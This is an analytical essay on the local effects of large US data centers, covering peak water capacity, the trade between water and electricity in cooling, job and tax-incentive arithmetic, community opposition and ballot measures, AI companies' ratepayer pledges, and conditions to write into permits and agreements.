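Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers consume about 75 percent of what they withdraw, compared with 12 percent for other customers of public water systems. If data centers remain as water-intensive as in 2024, in 2030 they would account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from US public systems but 4 to 7 percent of consumption. Both figures are correct, but data centers' share looks several times larger when measured by consumption.

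Neither figure shows whether a town can supply enough water to a particular site. A water system's treatment plants, pumps and pipes must be large enough for its busiest day, and a data center with evaporative cooling uses most of its water in hot weather. The data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times.

A data center that averages 1 million gallons of water a day withdraws 365 million gallons a year, or about 0.003 percent of the nation's public supply. If its peak is six times its average, it needs 6 million gallons on the hottest day. A developer requested that amount in Newton County, Georgia, where a representative of the county's water authority said, "we just don't have the water". The request could have used up all the spare supply there.

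Other places have turned to expanding their water systems. A town in Wisconsin had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare when a developer asked for 1.2 million, and the developer paid more than $100 million for upgrades. In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta's campus may have to wait until 2031 for its full 8 million gallons a day because the regional expansion takes about six years. That expansion, which also serves other users, costs more than $1 billion.

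Han and colleagues estimate that data centers nationwide will need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If data centers cut their water use per unit of computing by 10 percent a year, they would need 227 million to 604 million gallons a day of new capacity. Operators rarely disclose peak demand, so the researchers inferred it from utility records and planning documents. Some of those records list the most a site is allowed to take, which may be more than it ever uses.

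The new capacity would be worth $58 billion at most, and probably closer to $10 billion. The industry could afford even the higher sum, which is what 1.5 GW of data centers costs at Abilene's prices, but small water utilities often cannot afford new capacity. Spending more would also not make the capacity available much sooner.

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten US sites by the share of the local water utility's peak-day capacity that each data center would evaporate, which ranges from 0.2 percent to 134 percent. At the low end, water is a weak reason to oppose a project, while at the high end the utility cannot serve it without expanding. Shaolei Ren co-wrote this paper, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* and "The Unpaid Toll", so the three are not independent confirmation of one another.

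### Trading water for electricity

Evaporation removes heat cheaply, because each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours. A site that produces 100 MW of heat and removes all of it this way on a hot day evaporates

100,000 kW × 24 hours ÷ 2.5 = 960,000 gallons.

If it evaporates 75 percent of what it withdraws, it must take in about 1.3 million gallons that day.

Dry cooling uses almost no water, but its fans and refrigeration need more power. Han and colleagues cite a Louisiana project where evaporative cooling is expected to cut electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks. At those rates, a site that draws 100 MW at peak with evaporative cooling would draw 133 to 154 MW without it. The increase should be smaller at sites whose chips tolerate warmer coolant.

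The extra electricity demand from waterless cooling comes on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity, and the power plants that supply it may use water elsewhere. A developer's promise to use no water can shift demand from the water utility to the electric utility. Officials should ask for the peak demand for both water and electricity, in gallons and megawatts, under each cooling design.

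An official who is told that a data center uses "closed-loop cooling" should ask how the heat leaves the site. The term may refer only to the sealed loop that carries heat away from the chips, while towers outside still evaporate water.

### Errors in water claims

Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* overstated how much water a planned Google data center in Cerrillos, a community of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile, could use compared with its residents. Hao wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population, but her figure for the residents' water use was in the wrong unit, which made it a thousand times too small. Andy Masley, a writer who has published several critiques of claims about AI and water, challenged the comparison in November 2025, and Hao published a correction the next month.

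Google's project could have drawn up to 169 liters of water a second, or 14.6 million liters a day. That is 166 liters for each of the 88,000 residents, close to what one person ordinarily uses at home. The original claim was wrong, since it would be true only if each resident used about a sixth of a liter a day. Masley put the data center's likely use at about a fifth of the community's, because a permit sets a maximum and sites usually take less.

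Even by the corrected figure, this is a very large customer for one community. Akinade and colleagues note that a Chilean environmental court partially overturned Google's permit in 2024.

Masley also objected to the book's figure of up to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year for AI worldwide by 2027. The figure comes from a study Ren coauthored, where it is a projection of withdrawals, which include water that power plants use and return. The study's estimate of consumption was about a tenth as large.

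He argues more broadly that the water issue is mostly overstated. Data centers use a fraction of 1 percent of US fresh water, far less than farms and other industries, and individual users save almost no water by avoiding chatbots. He is right on both points, but a national average doesn't show whether a data center will strain one town's treatment plant in August or one river in a drought. Akinade and colleagues cite estimates that a 250 MW data center would take 43 percent of the river flow available during a drought at Phoenix, but almost none of it at The Dalles, Oregon. Even The Dalles needs more water from a reservoir on federal land before its data centers can keep expanding.

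## Jobs, taxes, company promises and local votes

A company that wants to build a data center usually offers the community construction work, some permanent jobs and a larger tax base. In return, it often asks for lower taxes and quick approval. Officials can check much of the offer with simple arithmetic. They should do so before they vote, because they have much less bargaining power afterward.

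### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Most of the jobs end when construction does. OpenAI expects its Pike County campus in Ohio to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years but only 2,500 long-term ones. If the 35,000 counts each year of one person's work as a job, as many economic models do, an average of about 5,800 people would be working there at a time. Officials could ask OpenAI whether it counted this way.

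Permanent jobs are also few for the size of the sites. The Abilene agreement requires 357 full-time jobs with an average salary of $57,600 by 2030, according to Que Onda Magazine's *Oracle Seeks Lower Tax Bill on Massive Texas Data Center*. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* forecasts 1,000 permanent jobs at Meta's expanded Hyperion campus.

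| Site | Permanent jobs | Planned IT power | Jobs per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 357 (required) | 824 MW | 43 |
| Pike County, Ohio | 2,500 (forecast) | 8,000 MW | 31 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,000 (forecast) | 5,000 MW | 20 |

Economic models give much higher job counts because, as Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid explain, the models add indirect jobs at suppliers and induced jobs supported by workers' spending. *Data Centers: The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* (2026) cites a Brazilian estimate of 1,860 permanent positions for a 100 MW data center, a ratio at least 43 times those in the table. A data center company helped commission that estimate.

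The same paper argues that a data center should get credit for the jobs its computing makes possible elsewhere. A national government can reasonably count those jobs, but they are wherever the customers are, so the county that gave up the taxes may get none of them.

The most careful US evidence comes from Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, reported in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Counties that attract data centers were already growing faster than others, so Bahar and Wright compared places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. They found roughly 100 to 200 additional jobs in a typical county, no change in wages, and home prices 2 to 5 percent higher, which helps owners and hurts renters. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though the findings are not especially favorable to them. The data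 end in 2024, before most of the gigawatt campuses.

Other studies summarized by Ma found that total private employment rose by 3.5 to 5 percent after a county's first large data center. In a county with 40,000 private-sector jobs, that would be 1,400 to 2,000 more jobs, about ten times the Brookings figure. Comparing data center counties with ordinary ones can count growth that was already under way as an effect of the data center, which may explain part of the gap. Ma also reports that the benefits are weaker or negligible in rural counties, where many of the largest campuses are going.

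### Who collects the taxes and who gives them up

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the best-known county to gain from data centers. The 2024 report by the state auditor JLARC also found that data centers supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue in Virginia's established markets, of which Loudoun is by far the largest. The county taxes the computers in its data centers every year and has used the money to lower its tax rate on homes. But Virginia exempts those computers from sales tax, so taxpayers in the rest of the state helped pay for Loudoun's gain. The exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings.

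Georgia has the same split between local gains and state losses. According to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a typical three-building complex near Atlanta owes $33.6 million a year in local property tax, of which local governments collect $27.8 million. The state gave up $474.2 million through its sales tax exemption in fiscal year 2025 and got back $41.5 million, or 9 percent, from the data centers that the exemption attracted. The audit's summary puts the return at 4 percent, which does not match the audit's own revenue figures.

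The estimated effect of a tax exemption depends on what share of data centers would have come without it. In the Georgia audit, university researchers put that share at 70 percent. They first credited the exemption with 5,471 operations jobs, then corrected the figure to 1,641 five weeks later, as the property analyst Boring points out. The corrected figure is 30 percent of the original, which apparently included jobs that would have existed without the exemption. The industry says 90 percent of data center investment would not have occurred without such programs, Pluribus News reports.

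Suppose a share s of Georgia's data centers came only because of the exemption. The state loses tax only on the others, and it gains revenue from the ones it attracted. If 30 percent of them bring in $41.5 million, all of them would bring in about $138 million. The exemption breaks even when

(1 − s) × $474 million = s × $138 million,

which gives s = 0.77. At the auditors' 30 percent, the state loses about $290 million a year. At the industry's 90 percent, it comes out $77 million ahead. This assumes that the data centers are similar and leaves out local taxes.

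The evidence favors a low share for the largest sites. Bahar and Wright found that incentives equal about 2 percent of investment in counties where the big technology companies build, and concluded that power, land and fiber-optic lines decide the location. Yet Meta's representatives told Louisiana that Hyperion was a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025). Meta had good reason to say this whether or not it was true. The claim may also hold only for a single state. At least 36 states have tax breaks, according to Angelo (2026) in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, so a state that drops its exemption alone could lose a project that would have been built somewhere in the country anyway.

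Sales tax exemptions for data centers can cost states far more than forecast. In 2023 Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in 2025, but two years later it raised the figure to more than $1 billion, AJC (2026) reports. These exemptions are prone to overruns because they usually have no cap, and chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center. Louisiana's legislative staff could not estimate the cost of their state's exemption, partly because the law sets no limit for the program or any one recipient (News From The States). Fourteen states do not disclose what their data center tax breaks cost.

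### The public cost of one permanent job

On April 21, 2026, commissioners in Guadalupe County, Texas, approved an estimated $500 million tax abatement for CloudBurst, a developer that plans to invest $14.5 billion there. County documents forecast 480 jobs over six years, according to The Real Deal (2026). If all of them are permanent, the cost is

$500 million ÷ 480 = $1.04 million per job.

Spread over ten years, the abatement comes to $104,000 per job each year, nearly twice the average salary that the Abilene agreement requires. But the county is forgoing taxes rather than paying this money out, so it gives up no revenue it could have collected if CloudBurst would have gone elsewhere without the abatement. If there was an even chance that the company would have come anyway, the expected cost is half as large, about $520,000 per job over the decade.

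Estimates for Hyperion are higher and much less certain. Angelo cites a Sherwood News calculation that applied a 9.56 percent sales tax to about $35 billion of GPUs, for a tax break of $3.3 billion. That is $6.6 million for each of the 500 jobs Meta originally promised. But the 9.56 percent rate combines state and local taxes, and News From The States reports that Richland Parish, where the campus is, collects no sales tax. Some other local body, such as the school board, evidently does, because Louisiana Economic Development credits higher local sales tax collections with helping to fund $50,000 bonuses for the parish's teachers. At the state's 5 percent rate alone, the break would be $1.75 billion, or $3.5 million per job.

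Both figures cover one purchase of chips. The exemption lasts 20 years, and Meta can renew it for ten more. If Meta replaced the GPUs every five years at the same price, the $3.3 billion would become about $13 billion over the 20 years. To qualify, a project needs to create only 50 permanent jobs and invest $200 million (Louisiana Economic Development).

Property tax breaks can be tied more closely to jobs. In Hyperion's second phase, Meta becomes eligible for a 60 percent reduction by 2032 if it creates 300 permanent jobs that pay about $93,000 or more, and for 80 percent if it creates 500, according to the radio station KPEL. Such a deal still gives no extra reward for creating more than 500 jobs, however large the campus becomes.

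Officials also need to watch the valuation. Abilene's agreement taxes 15 percent of the site's assessed value through 2035, and Oracle estimated that the city would still receive $30 million a year, according to Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. Oracle then asked for a lower assessment. At a hypothetical tax rate of 2 percent, every $1 billion removed from the assessment costs local governments

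$1 billion × 0.15 × 0.02 = $3 million a year.

The article also describes a housing crisis in Abilene, which a forecast of tax revenue would not include.

### The critics' argument

Critics with different concerns make similar arguments. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land, labor and resources and justified doing so as a mission that would benefit everyone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that companies use AGI to shut down debate. An objection to a gas turbine looks petty if a machine that will cure diseases is nearly here.

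Local groups also say they were not consulted. In Harwood, North Dakota, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025. Residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September, according to Michael Swartz, who led the opposition (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Dozens of Louisiana officials involved in large projects, including Hyperion, have signed such agreements, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centers for years before the projects became an election issue.

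The argument at its strongest is that neighbors live with the noise, the traffic and sometimes the exhaust for decades, starting with construction, while most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. Officials commit to the site while the terms are still secret. AGI, the benefit that is supposed to outweigh all of this, has no agreed test and no date by which a resident could say that the company had failed to deliver it. None of this relies on disputed figures for water or electricity bills. Faivre and Cen make the point in economic terms, arguing that the people who cause AI's costs are generally not the ones who bear them.

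OpenAI's pledge to neighbors, *Stargate Community* (2026), gives the critics some support by opening with the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also says there that AI already helps hundreds of millions of people with their health every week and that demand keeps growing. This is a fair reply to the charge that the gains are speculative, since about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 served existing users. It is a weaker reply on fairness, because people living near the campus in Abilene get the same ChatGPT as people in Boston, who have no campus nearby.

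Other companies respond by pointing to local benefits. Meta (2026) says it pays the full cost of Hyperion's energy and water, and that its agreements with Entergy will save the utility's customers more than $2.6 billion, most of it over 20 years. Those savings are forecasts and depend on Meta staying. Applied Digital told Rogelberg it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Such meetings are much less useful if they begin after officials have agreed to the terms.

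Loudoun's budget and the teachers' bonuses in Richland Parish show that some communities benefit from these projects, so critics go too far when they claim that communities gain nothing. Elected officials also approved most of the projects. But that consent means little if voters cannot learn what their officials are considering, so the complaint about secrecy is the hardest for the companies to answer.

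### Testing the promises

In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge its data centers enough to cover the new power plants, transmission lines and grid upgrades they need (The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026)). It also promised not to ask local governments to cut its property taxes. Within days, OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" at every Stargate site.

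Anthropic pledged on February 11 to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, according to a public tracker by the developer pranava0x0. It also offered to estimate and cover the price increases its demand causes where new generation is not yet running. The other companies' pledges are vague about these increases, which reach households in PJM through the capacity price.

In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power for their data centers and to pay for it whether or not they used it.

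OpenAI published its National Community Compact on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), the company promises to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure, provide financial assurances in case a project shrinks or fails, and publish each site's water and electricity use. It also promises to commission independent noise studies, write a separate compact for each community, and avoid nondisclosure agreements with public officials, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets.

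| Promise | Who is bound | Sites covered | Main costs left out | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January | Microsoft | Its AI data centers, including those it builds for OpenAI | Higher market prices for power | Regulators, once an approved rate includes it |
| OpenAI, January | OpenAI, which relies on its partners to deliver | Every Stargate site | Air pollution and noise; no method for measuring price effects | Nobody, unless a partner's contract includes it |
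| Anthropic, February | Anthropic | Sites developed for it; it was still studying leased space in existing ones | Air pollution and noise | Nobody directly |
| White House, March | The companies that signed | Their data centers in the US | Higher market prices; pollution from new plants | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| OpenAI's Compact, November | OpenAI | Future US campuses that it owns and operates | Everything at leased sites; no noise or water limits | Nobody, until a local agreement makes it a contract |

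The Compact is OpenAI's most detailed promise but covers fewer sites than the one from January. It does not apply to Abilene because that campus already exists, and a new campus with the same ownership would not qualify either. The national Compact also does not cover the Pike County campus, OpenAI's largest planned site, because OpenAI is only leasing it. OpenAI has made separate promises there, including annual reports and an Ohio Community Compact that it was still discussing with residents in August. Officials at any leased site should ask both the tenant and the owner for the same terms in writing.

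Some commitments are also weaker than they sound. OpenAI has promised to publish noise studies, which would show residents how loud a site is but would not oblige the company to make it quieter. A "preference" for low-water cooling still allows cooling that uses more water.

Deutscher reports that OpenAI has asked lawmakers to make several of these commitments mandatory for the whole industry. Its proposals include public terms for tax incentives and ways to recover the incentives when developers fall short. If legislators agree, regulators could enforce the rules at leased sites too. In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, Sataua (2026) records more doubt about the new name than about the promises. The brand strategist Allen Adamson told her that renaming something doesn't solve a problem.

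OpenAI has also committed $80 million beyond its taxes in Effingham County, Georgia. This includes $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 county students, or about $340 each. Gifts like this benefit residents, but they do not offset a particular harm, and a county should not accept them in place of a noise limit.

### What the opposition has achieved

Local opposition blocked 48 data centers worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Angelo. That total doesn't show how many of the developers built elsewhere. More than seven in ten Americans told Gallup they oppose having a data center where they live.

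Miklian (2026) found in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* that local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions on data centers by October 2026, 534 of them that year. More than half of those counties had no recorded project when they acted. The moratoria often exempt the project that prompted them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers for 180 days but let two projects already in permitting continue. Independence exempted a Nebius project already under review.

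It is unclear how much construction the restrictions prevent. In counties that passed a restriction within six months of a project's announcement, 16 percent of projects had started construction, compared with 47 percent of projects elsewhere. But most projects in the first group were announced in 2026 and had little time to start. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and project size, the difference shrank to 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 17 points fewer to 2 points more. Developers canceled 24 projects in the first group, but they canceled ten of those before the restriction passed, so it cannot have directly caused those ten cancellations.

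Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction in the six months after a project was announced. Reporters had covered 60 percent of projects by the month of the announcement in places with at least three local news outlets, compared with 40 percent elsewhere. Residents of counties without a newspaper may need to read the planning board's agenda to learn about a project.

Statewide moratoria have had less success. Maine's legislature passed one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of large AI data centers nationwide. The politics may be changing. In an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban. Texas, which has several Stargate sites, has just elected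 a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who vowed to freeze data centers.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one of the measures, 21 of which were in Ohio.

Other counts differ. Redbud Consulting lists 45 measures with one win for data centers, while Miklian lists 42 in eight states with none. The one win was in Harwood, where 325 of 430 voters rejected stricter rules for large industrial projects in general. Miklian probably omits Harwood because the list includes only questions specifically about data centers. In Miklian's set, support for the restrictive side ranged from 60 to 88 percent, and about three-quarters of the places had voted Republican for president in 2024. Ten of the 42 questions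 were only advisory. Towns tend to hold such votes when opponents are already organized, so the results overstate opposition in the average town, though the margins were very large.

### Conditions to write into a permit or agreement

US courts require permit conditions to relate to the project's own effects and to be roughly proportional to them. Noise limits fit easily into a permit, but school grants and job targets belong in a development or tax abatement agreement, which the company signs voluntarily in exchange for something. State law may limit both, so a county needs legal advice before negotiating.

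| Condition | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| The owner, the operator, the main tenant and any later buyer are all bound, and a parent company guarantees payment | A promise from a company that does not own the site, or a signature from a company with no assets |
| Before the vote, the county publishes the tenant's name, peak power and water use, on-site generators and all tax terms | Residents finding out after officials have committed |
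| The tax break has a limit in dollars and an end date, including for replacement chips | A cost that grows with every purchase |
| The company pays a minimum sum each year, whatever the assessed value | Appeals and falling equipment values that shrink the tax base |
| The company earns each year's abatement by proving its number of permanent jobs and their pay | Jobs that never appear |
| Construction waits for a signed electricity contract that covers minimum payments and cancellation | Other customers paying for unused lines and plants |
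| Noise and emission limits apply at all hours, with continuous public monitoring and daily fines | Studies that record a problem without fixing it |
| Each phase needs its own approval | A small project that becomes a very large one |
| A bond covers removal of the equipment and unpaid obligations | An abandoned or half-built site |

The parent company's guarantee matters because developers often sign through a separate company. Hyperion's tax break, for example, goes to Laidley LLC, a Meta affiliate registered in Delaware. The condition on phases would also matter for Hyperion, since the plan has grown from $10 billion to more than $50 billion.

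Under a draft agreement in Haskell County, Texas, the developer would pay 25 percent of its county taxes or $425,000 a year, whichever is greater, plus $600,000 a year per phase in community and public service payments (CivicIQ). The $425,000 minimum would protect the county if the property's assessed value fell, but it is small compared with the first phase's cost of about $1 billion.

Bonds need the same check. For a planned chip factory in a different Texas incentive program, the state Comptroller lists a performance bond of $21.3 million against a tax benefit of $212.8 million, or 10 percent. If Guadalupe County had a bond of that proportion and a clause requiring CloudBurst to repay the abatement for any missing jobs, CloudBurst would owe $250 million if only half of the 480 jobs appeared. The bond would cover $50 million, and the county would have to collect the rest from a company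 that might no longer have the money. Granting the abatement one year at a time, after the company has proved its job numbers, avoids most of this risk because the county never has to recover taxes it has already given up.
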